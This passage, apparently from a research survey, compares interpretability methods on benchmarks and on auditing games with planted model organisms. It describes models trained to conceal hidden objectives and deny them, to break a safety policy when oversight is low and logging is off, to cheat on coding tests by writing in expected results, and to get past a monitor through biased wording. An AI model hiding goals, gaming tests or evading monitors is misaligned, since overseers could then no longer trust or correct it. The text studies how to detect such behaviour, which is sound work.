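*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods on several behaviours. None of them is agreement, but the results show how much a method's score depends on the task. The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were working out which name comes next ("John gave an apple to"), adding and subtracting, answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and answering school science questions. Two of these tasks had been studied thoroughly, and the researchers added two that hardly anyone had studied to check that earlier progress wasn't just tuning to familiar tasks.

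One half of the benchmark tests circuit-finding. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, and the score is the average distance between their faithfulness and 1:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

Here $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model's connections. A lower score is better. If every circuit with up to half the connections had a faithfulness of 0.8 and every larger one had a faithfulness of 1, the score would be $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$.

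The table gives scores for Llama in every column but the last. Arora and colleagues added RelP later. The last column is for a model that Mueller and colleagues trained, in the style of InterpBench, to use a known circuit for the names task. That column's score measures how well a method ranks the true circuit's connections above others, so higher is better.

| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Known circuit |
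|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, steps along the input | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, steps along activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| EAP with average values | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |
| Attribution patching on whole parts | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
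| The same with integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

All three kinds of conclusion can fail here, and the strongest fails most often. The four EAP variants do far better than random on every task, so the conclusion that they work carries over from one task to another. It doesn't carry over for information flow routes, a method that keeps a connection if what one part of the model writes resembles what the next part reads. Within a single model, this method does well above random on arithmetic but worse than random on names.

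Method rankings are less stable across behaviours. EAP-IG with steps along activations ties for first place on names and arithmetic, but is the worst of the four EAP variants on both sets of science questions. It is also the best method on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which failed on names in Llama, does as well on that circuit as EAP-IG with steps along the input, which Mueller and colleagues rank best overall. Results on the known circuit are therefore a poor guide to the other results, though they cover only one small model and use a different measure.

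EAP's error score rises from 0.01 on names to 0.18 on hard science questions. Nearly every method gets worse as the tasks get harder, so scores on easy behaviours are likely to make a method look better than it would on harder ones. The scores may also miss mistakes, because they are based on faithfulness, which Geng and colleagues found can give the worse circuit a higher score.

RelP doesn't clearly keep its ranking from one test to another. On agreement in Llama it beat integrated gradients in almost every setting, although Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had found the two comparable on Pythia-70m. On MIB its average is 0.08, the same as plain EAP's, even though Arora and colleagues reported the best of several RelP variants. On the names task RelP and EAP both score 0.01, although RelP had estimated the effects of GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs far more accurately than attribution patching on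 that task. A circuit made of whole heads and MLPs can apparently score well even when the estimates behind it are rough, so a method can lose a large advantage when the measure changes, even if the behaviour stays the same.

### DAS on the same benchmark

The other half of MIB asks whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the "1" that people carry when they add. In 17 + 25, the 7 and the 5 make 12, so there is a 1 to carry. In 30 + 47 there isn't. If a method has found where the model keeps the carried 1, then copying that value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such predictions that come true, averaged over layers. These are some of the results for Llama:

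| Method | Carried 1 | Position of the right answer | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 54% | 77% | 75% |
| Selected dimensions of the activation | 47% | 66% | 68% |
| Selected SAE features | 38% | 58% | 64% |
| Selected principal components | 37% | 53% | 62% |
| Whole activation | 35% | 46% | 53% |

DAS leads here and almost everywhere else in MIB. One exception is the carried 1 in Gemma-2, where every method is at chance. Mueller and colleagues don't find the lead surprising, because DAS is the only method that trains its features on the variable in question. On CausalGym, the control task eliminated a similar lead. MIB has no such control and doesn't include linear probes, so DAS's lead is open to the same doubts on each behaviour.

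Copying the whole activation scored second only to DAS on agreement, but here it comes last. This is probably because little besides number affects the verb in an agreement pair, so copying everything does no harm. The city questions also test whether changing a city's continent leaves its language unchanged, and copying everything changes both. Marks and colleagues found SAE features far better than "neurons" for agreement circuits, but on MIB the features do no better than ordinary dimensions of the activation. Marks and colleagues were looking for a circuit, while the MIB test is for finding a single variable, so a ranking from one may not hold in the other.

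Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used MIB. They found "no clear winner" among the circuit-finding methods, because the best one depended on the measure. One entry, which isolates the effect of whole paths through the network, scored 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 and 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where random circuits score 0.72. Two non-linear versions of DAS beat the original on most of the variables they were tried on, raising the score for continents in Llama from 75% to 83% or 84%. But Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find variables that the model doesn't have.

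MIB still covers a narrow sample of behaviours. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) argues that benchmarks as tightly controlled as MIB and InterpBench reveal little about frontier models. That is a little harsh on MIB, which includes real exam questions, but MIB tests no safety-relevant behaviour. Barez and colleagues say the field still lacks shared benchmarks that cover such behaviours alongside factual recall and reasoning.

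### Does anyone know how far rankings carry over?

No published study seems to correlate the rankings of interpretability methods across tasks, although the idea is old. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) proposed a large grid, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance in the cells, that researchers could use to predict which method would suit a new problem.

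MIB's seven circuit-finding methods for Llama, leaving out RelP, form 21 pairs for a rough comparison. In 17 of them, the method that scores higher on multiple choice also scores higher on hard science questions. But 12 of those 17 pairs match one of the four EAP variants against one of the three weaker methods. Among the EAP variants themselves, the order is the same on both tasks in three of six pairs, the number expected by chance. A test on one task seems able to weed out poor methods without showing which of the good ones is best.

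Other fields have measured this properly, with mixed results. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) compared prediction algorithms on randomly generated tasks and on clinically meaningful ones, using two sources of hospital data. Agreement between the rankings was 76% to 92%. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for models that classify library texts, ranked 24 models much as real collections did. It notes that the order of the models can be useful even when their scores don't carry over.

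*SPBench* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested methods for cleaning up seismic recordings on synthetic and real data, and compared the two rankings of methods using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For removing random noise, $\tau$ was 0.73, so about 86% of pairs kept their order, but 70% of the methods did noticeably worse on real data. For separating overlapping recordings, every method did better on real data, but $\tau$ was only 0.24. In each of these comparisons, the methods did the same kind of job on both sides. Agreement and deception are much less alike, so even the good results from health data probably overstate how well success on one predicts success on the other.

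### From one language to another

The best evidence of transfer from agreement itself comes from other languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used DAS to find the direction that switches "is" to "are" after an English subject. They then tested whether the same direction worked in other languages, for example by switching "è" to "sono" in Italian. They did this at every layer of four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, using whichever of 15 languages had the relevant grammar. They also tested gender in pronouns ("James lied because he") and filler–gap sentences ("I know what she saw").

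In all four models and for all three constructions, directions learned in one language worked significantly better in other languages than in two controls. One control used arbitrary words such as "dog" and "run" as the answers. The other applied the direction to a different construction, so that a direction for number had to change "he" to "she". Transfer was also stronger between languages with similar syntax, at every sentence position the researchers examined. Belonging to the same language family predicted transfer less consistently, and model size by itself made no significant difference.

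The transfer makes it more likely that the directions record number, even though DAS easily creates effects of its own, because a direction trained only to produce "are" has no obvious reason to produce "sono". The transfer could also occur if the model represents words and their translations alike, in which case the direction would record particular words rather than number. To test this, Boguraev and colleagues replaced the answers with other grammatical ones, and the directions still mostly did better than in the controls. They could not run this check for gender, because no suitable alternatives exist in all the languages.

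This partly answers the worry that calibration on English agreement applies only to English. A direction found in English is likely to have some effect in Italian in the same model, and less in a language with very different syntax. But this shows that a particular finding about number carries over, not that the method's reliability does. Likewise, the weak effect of these directions on other constructions doesn't count against DAS, because a record of number should have little effect on "he" and "she". DAS also found effective directions for pronouns and filler–gap sentences when trained on them, but that is weak evidence of its reliability, since it can do the same for "dog" and "give". Its error rate on all three constructions is still unknown.

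## Do the methods that work on grammar find behaviours deliberately trained into a model?

Researchers who test a method on subject–verb agreement already know which behaviour they want it to explain. People who audit a model for unwanted behaviour usually don't know what they are looking for or whether there is anything to find. They can practise on model organisms, which are models that other researchers have deliberately trained to behave in some unusual way. They can then check their conclusions against what the training was meant to produce, but they have no known mechanism to check against.

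In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective, to get high scores from the reward model (the program that scores a model's answers during training), and trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successful investigators inspected the model's active SAE features. But SAEs were one of several techniques used in the game, so the result doesn't show how much they contributed.

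People can play such a game only once with each model, because afterwards they know the answer. Newer benchmarks use AI agents as investigators instead, and researchers can restart an agent from scratch as often as they like.

### Ten examples and one tool

A tool's success means little if the investigator could have found the behaviour just by talking to the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to rule this out. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, to use hidden rules to decide whether to buy a car, choose a film or violate a safety policy. Each input has ten fields, such as the car's year, colour and horsepower, and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. Under one safety-policy rule, the model answers "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

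A third of the models learned to give only the answer, a third to add the true reason, and a third to add a false reason that cites fields the rule doesn't use. Zhong and colleagues could therefore see how much a tool adds when the model's stated reason is true, false or absent.

Every method starts from the same ten inputs and the model's answers to them. GPT-5.1 reads these and one tool's output on the same inputs, then writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies this rule to 90 new inputs, and the score is the share of GPT-4.1's predictions that match the model's answers. The black-box baseline goes through the same steps without a tool.

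There is a limit to what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's answer to a new input $X$. If $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the given information, then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $I$ measures how much information about the answer the tool's output adds to the examples and the explanation. If the explanation gives the whole rule correctly, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool can't help.

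The table shows the average accuracy of the main methods. The logit lens turns activations from the middle of the model into words by treating them as if they came from the last layer. Circuit tracing produces a graph of which features influenced which others. The vote among decision trees is an ordinary program that finds trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a vote among them on each new input.

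| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores for each field | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient size for each field | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Nothing (black-box baseline) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
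| Nothing (vote among decision trees) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, reading the explanation beat every interpretability tool. Otherwise, agents using the two gradient methods did best, with RelP about four or five percentage points above the baseline. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. RelP's lead over the baseline grew to about ten points when the agent saw only three examples. Without explanations, its lead was about 6.5 points for rules with two or three fields and 3.6 points for rules with four, where every method scored between 57% and 61%.

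RelP's lead looks less impressive beside the vote among decision trees, which uses no information from inside the model. The vote comes within 2.6 points of RelP when there is no explanation and within 0.2 points when the explanation is false. It has the advantage of being given the fact that the rule is a decision tree, but part of RelP's gain in accuracy could still come from making better use of the ten examples.

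RelP has a clearer advantage in identifying which fields the rule uses. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong fields. Without explanations, RelP's F1 was 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the vote and 61.6% for the black-box baseline. An agent can identify the right fields and still predict badly, because it also needs the thresholds and how the tests combine.

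Results for any single model are very noisy. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran the RelP agent five times on one of Pando's three-field models. The agent never found the whole rule, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. A difference of a few points is therefore meaningful only when averaged over many models, which Pando provides.

### What a model represents and what it decides

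Zhong and colleagues think that most of the tools failed because they show what a model represents, not what its decision depends on. A model that reads about a black BMW represents the colour whether or not the colour affects its answer, so a list of active concepts will include "black" either way.

To test this explanation, they used each method to score five fields, each with two possible values, in 80 car-buying models. Whether a model's rule used a field explained about 56% of the variation in scores for RelP, 19% for gradient size and only 2% for the logit lens. The identity of the field explained 47% of the variation for the logit lens and 3% for RelP. The logit lens therefore gave some fields high scores in model after model, regardless of the rule.

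This explanation fits the logit lens well, but it doesn't fully account for the SAE features. The SAE tool in the table above ranked features by their gradients, and its scores didn't depend on the field or the rule. It avoided the logit lens's bias but still provided no useful information about the decision.

Zhong and colleagues also gave Claude Code about 25 hours to find a better method. It tried 78 variants and improved on RelP's accuracy by only one or two points. They take this as a sign that a large improvement may need substantially new methods.

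Pando advises trusting its negative results more than its positive ones. In its tests, the words that describe each field sit together in the input, so their attribution scores are easy to add up. A real model's decision may depend on something that no particular words express, so the success of gradient methods may not carry over. A tool that fails even under Pando's favourable conditions seems unlikely to succeed on a harder problem.

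The argument is reasonable, but the negative results also have limits. The SAEs came from the original Gemma model, and nobody retrained them on the 720 copies. An SAE can't have a feature for a rule that the model learned later, although it might have features for the rule's parts. Auditors often use SAEs this way, so the finding is relevant to practice, but it doesn't show what an SAE trained on the copies could do.

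### Agents with more freedom

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, set a more open-ended task. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours and not confess to it. The behaviours include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and only positive feedback for researchers from Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from transcripts of an assistant showing it, and half from made-up documents describing an AI system that has it.

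The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end it named up to ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had a second language model write the beginnings of many texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One made the model write what a user might say next, and the other chose the first words of its reply. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, none of the three did better than plain chat.

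The tools that use a model's internals were less successful. On the easiest quarter of the models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on the rest they made little difference or lowered it. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, did worst when the direction was meant to make the model more honest. The success rate fell to 22.3% because the steered models often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

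SAEs did help in some cases. One model argued against regulation when users asked about specific AI laws. On one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAEs, whose active features concerned regulation and criticism of government. But the investigator found it in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

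### Why useful evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by having a language model judge whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. A tool could do well on this test and still fail to help the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Some of the gap comes from agents not using the tools and evidence they have. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of text completion, the investigator never tried it. In other cases, the investigator saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not look for cheating.

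It is hard to decide which hypothesis to test when almost any behaviour is possible. Researchers studying subject-verb agreement don't have to decide, because the question is always whether the verb is singular or plural. A feature labelled "plural noun" is useful to them, but someone who wasn't already asking about number might overlook it in a list of thousands.

AuditBench results therefore depend on the investigator as well as the tool, and a more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might use the same evidence better. Better tools can also simplify the investigator's job. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a method that trains language models to report the behaviours they have learned, and gives its success rate on AuditBench as 59%, only slightly above the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best black-box tool.

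Zhong and colleagues object that AuditBench did not give its tools equal chances. Their example is Petri, an automated auditor that tries many conversations with a model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it from 106 starting instructions, but they collected SAE features on a fixed set of 50 general prompts. Petri's results left the investigator slightly worse off than chat alone (30.9%), so the three winning tools are a better example. The investigator could give those tools a hint and get new prompts on the topic, while the SAE's 50 prompts stayed the same. If none of the 50 concerned AI laws, a feature that is active only in discussions of AI laws would never have appeared.

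The comparison still shows which of these tools, as Sheshadri and colleagues set them up, helped an investigator. It doesn't show whether a model's internals contain less useful evidence than its answers. Pando is better suited to that question because it gives every method the same inputs, although it leaves out the work of choosing them.

### Traces of the training

The best AuditBench tool worked far better on models that had learned their behaviour from documents than on those that had learned it from transcripts. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups. Since its overall success rate was 58.0%, it must have averaged only about 31% on the transcript-trained groups. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may reproduce them when asked to continue a text. There would be no such documents for an unwanted behaviour that arose in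 ordinary training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow topic also leaves marks inside a model. They studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from documents, and others had learned to give bad advice, to keep a word secret or to love cats. For each one, they ran the original model and the trained one on 10,000 unrelated web texts and calculated the average difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

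$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{trained}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the middle-layer activation at position $j$ of text $x_i$, and $N$ is 10,000. If the training had affected only conversations about cats, these differences should contain nothing about cats, because the texts were unrelated to cats.

The differences contained a great deal of information about the training. Minder and colleagues translated each difference into words, and for a model with false beliefs about baking, the words included "Culinary". They also added the difference to the trained model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When they did this to the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

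An agent given this evidence and allowed five prompts of its own identified the general topic of the training for 91% of the model organisms. With no prompts, it succeeded for 82%. The best agent without the evidence succeeded for 39%, even though it was allowed 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect this is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always making words about baking slightly more likely. Consistent with this explanation, removing the difference made the trained models worse at predicting their training texts. In two of the three models they checked, it also made them better at predicting ordinary web text. The same method detected little or no trace of broad training, such as the kind that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant.

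A tool that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore have found the topic of the last training run. That can be useful to someone who suspects tampering, but it's weak evidence that the tool would find a behaviour that developed gradually in a model trained on a broad mix of data.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten on the topic greatly weakened the traces, and when the two amounts were equal, their agents on average no longer identified the topic. But some models trained on the mixed data learned the intended false facts less well.

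### One behaviour, seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues tested more systematically how the training method affects the results. They chose three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cake baking, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up. They trained each behaviour into a model in seven ways. Six added a separate round of training at the end, using documents, transcripts or pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh put the new material into the model's original DPO training instead.

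A stronger behaviour is easier to find, which could make one training method look more detectable than another. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the amount of training until all seven versions showed the behaviour about equally often, usually to within six percentage points. They note that AuditBench did not control for this. In all, they trained 61 models from two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

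The tools still succeeded much more often on some versions than on others, and the ranking of the training methods varied with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the model (OLMo or Gemma). The order in which a model saw its training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain these results. The closest thing to a regular pattern was that activation oracles and steering did badly on models whose original training included the new material.

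Unrelated data did not reliably make the behaviours harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made no real difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding that one part in ten of unrelated data was enough to make behaviours harder to find, even though Szablewski and colleagues used a much larger share.

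Copying a behaviour from one model to another had a larger effect on detection. Szablewski and colleagues trained a different base model on answers written by the trained models. The copies showed the behaviour about as often as the originals, but activation oracles identified it only 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. Two models can therefore behave almost alike on the relevant prompts and still differ greatly in how easily a tool finds the reason.

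SAEs gave so little valid signal in these tests that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. The other tools usually needed access to the original model as well as the model with the trained-in behaviour. Auditors of a leading company's new model may not have a suitable original to compare it with.

This inconsistency makes it hard to rank tools by their results on any single set of model organisms. A developer who tested only the submarine models might choose a different tool from a developer who tested only the Italian-food models, even if both sets were trained the same way. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways and giving no weight to a result from one model alone. Their models are small and the behaviours harmless, so we don't know whether results would vary as much on larger models with more worrying behaviours.

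### Models that training has damaged

Training a behaviour into a model can also harm its other abilities. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a post by the research group Arcadia Alignment, reports that many published model organisms follow instructions less well and have less consistent preferences than the models they came from. Some also repeat their training material for no apparent reason. In versions of AuditBench's document-trained models built from Qwen 14B, 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioned the fictional AI system or company from the training documents. In a sample of these, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt.

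A commenter replied that much of the decline was small or expected, since a model trained to be poetic, for example, will follow precise instructions less closely, but agreed that unusually prominent behaviours are a problem for tests of auditing. One of the AuditBench researchers pointed out that their main results came from Llama, not Qwen. But the leaks are consistent with how well text completion worked on the Llama models trained on documents. In another comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, a group of independent researchers reported an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench with a tool that looks for such leaks. The tool collects many completions and picks out those to which a reference model assigns much lower probability than the trained model does.

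Wang and colleagues asked whether damage of this kind changes which interpretability methods succeed. They took 80 of Pando's models, which had learned by imitating correct answers, and trained new versions with DPO to follow the same rules. Both versions of each model followed the rule at least 95% of the time. On a test of general conversation, the original versions scored about 86% as well as the untouched Gemma model. Their step-by-step reasoning was also unnatural enough that a language model could tell it from Gemma's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The new versions were closer to Gemma on both measures.

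The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Four measures of model quality explained 25% of the variation in how much the lens's results changed, beyond what the size of the rule explained. Damage to the models may therefore have contributed to Pando's negative result for the logit lens, though a correlation can't show that it did. This is a reason to be a little more cautious about Pando's negative results.

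Behaviours were not always easier to find in more capable models. Wang and colleagues also trained medical models to be biased about patients' race, sex or age. A variant of the logit lens showed clearer signs of bias in the race-biased models that had better medical knowledge, but fewer signs in the sex-biased models that were better at conversation.

Their advice on training conflicts with that of Minder and colleagues. In all six of their comparisons, mixing in ordinary conversations made the medical models' reasoning less natural, because the models picked up the style of the added text. Wang and colleagues prefer to move the trained weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

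$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

The value of $q$ sets how much of its new training the model keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. In one model with an age bias, reducing $q$ to 0.8 restored some of the model's other abilities without weakening the bias. At 0.6 or below, the bias was too weak for the model to be a useful test.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid these problems by studying odd behaviours that models already have. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, searched tens of thousands of ordinary prompts for such behaviours and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 out of 30 attempts. Renaming two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 out of 30, so the original names had evidently caused most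 of the errors.

This works like a minimal pair in grammar, in that the effect of each edit is known but the mechanism is not. Karvonen and colleagues used these known effects to test interpretability tools. An agent read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. In some tests it could also use an activation oracle, SAE features or a natural-language autoencoder, which produces English descriptions of activations.

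None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for two models under study, for agents from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings. The tools changed some of the agent's answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they missed the relevant information or misled the agent.

Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviours are easier to find because they leave something unexpected in the activations. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the conversation. In the code example, everything relevant is already in the prompt, and the investigator needs to know how the parameter names affected the answer. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed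 the behaviour. Zhong and colleagues found a similar problem in Pando, where most tools showed what was present but not what affected the decision.

The agent without tools is a hard baseline to beat because modern language models are good at guessing why other models behave as they do. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, such as a model answering English prompts in Russian because of faulty training data. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour alone.

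Their test excluded interventions because these would come too close to carrying out the edit that the agent was supposed to predict. It also did not include gradient methods, so RelP, the most successful tool in Pando, still needs to be tested this way.

### How the results compare with agreement

No published study seems to have tested the same methods on both agreement and planted behaviours with the same measure. The comparison below is therefore indirect, and both the tasks and the models differ.

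| Method | On subject–verb agreement | On planted behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | About 200 neurons reproduce nearly all of the behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B | The best tool in Pando when models don't explain themselves truthfully |
| Gradient size | Finds the subject in 28% of sentences with small Llama models, where random scores find it in 24% | Second-best tool in Pando in the same conditions |
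| SAE features | Fewer than 100 account for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70m | No reliable gain in Pando and little in AuditBench |
| Changing activations | Can make BERT choose the wrong verb 85% of the time | Steering for honesty does harm in AuditBench |
| Linear probes and DAS | Both can switch the verb, but DAS also succeeds with arbitrary labels | Not among the tools in Pando or AuditBench |

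RelP does well on both grammar and trained behaviours. The rules it takes from layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than gradient size at finding the subject in Llama. In Pando, RelP also beats gradient size, but by only one to four points. Someone who had tested both methods on agreement would have chosen the better one for Pando but expected a much larger difference.

SAEs do much worse on planted behaviours than their results on agreement would suggest, but the tests measured different things. On agreement, researchers measured whether a set of features carried the information that determines the verb, which did not require anyone to understand the features. In Pando and AuditBench, an agent had to read the features' labels and work out what the model was doing. An SAE could separate a model's computation into the right parts and still be of little use to an agent that has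 only short and sometimes misleading labels for them.

RelP has also succeeded only where the investigator already had a particular output to explain. On subject-verb agreement it explains why the model preferred "are" to "is", and in Pando why it preferred "yes" to "no". An AuditBench investigator starts without such a pair, and finding one is most of the work. If an investigator already suspected that a model favoured Russia in policy discussions, RelP might help show which words in a prompt trigger this. Neither Pando nor AuditBench tests how well a method works once the investigator has such a suspicion.

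## Can deception and goals be given labels as reliable as those for agreement?

In AuditBench and Pando, researchers could mark an investigator's answer because they had chosen the behaviour and trained it into the model. Marking a deception detector is harder, because researchers need to know which of a model's replies are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody yet has examples with reliable enough labels, and that this is the main obstacle to progress. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, so a model that is mistaken doesn't count.

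Subject–verb agreement avoids nearly all of the difficulties.

| | Subject–verb agreement | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the label | Any fluent speaker | A researcher or another language model, by judging the reply |
| Minimal pairs | Change "keys" to "key" | Changing the prompt may also change what the model believes |
| Output to judge | One word with one alternative | Anything from a single letter to a long series of actions |
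| Depends on the model's beliefs | No | Yes |
| Reason to hide | None | Possibly a strong one |

The biggest difficulty is that a label for deception depends on what the model believes. The correct verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", whoever writes the sentence. But *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Researchers had trained only one of them to pursue it, so the same denial is a lie from one model and honest from the other, and nobody could tell which from the text alone.

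People usually work out what an animal believes from what it does and what it wants. If a hungry dog walks past an unattended sandwich, the dog probably hasn't noticed the food. Smith and colleagues point out that this reasoning works badly for language models, because we are unsure what they want, if anything. In an ordinary chat, a model also only writes text. If it says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, it isn't obvious which statement to treat as its belief.

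### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators but presumably doesn't plan to, unlike a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor.

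The model might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow. To find out, a researcher would have to change the model's evidence about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

Role-play is another reason to doubt the labels. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether everything is secure after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its answer "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and then assured the President that the documents were safe. By MASK's rules this is dishonest, because it contradicts facts in the prompt. But the model seems to have been writing fiction, and writing a character who lies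 is not the same as deceiving the reader.

Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the job of the person most likely to write such prompts. It often answered that they were an AI safety or machine-learning researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. The question itself may have made the model consider whether the scenario was real, so these answers don't prove that it had already noticed the scenario was artificial.

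A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini "You are Qwen", the name of a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit its real identity. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After MASK prompts, Gemini almost always dropped its assigned character when told that it could stop role-playing. So two prompts that seem to be equivalent ways to produce a lie may need different labels.

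### Ways to get better labels

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems. They think that each is useful but that none is enough.

One option is to look for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. These are much easier to produce than strategic deception. A detector of known falsehoods would miss misleading statements that are literally true, but an auditor could ask follow-up questions and run the detector on the answers. The label still depends on what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line of fiction should count as a falsehood.

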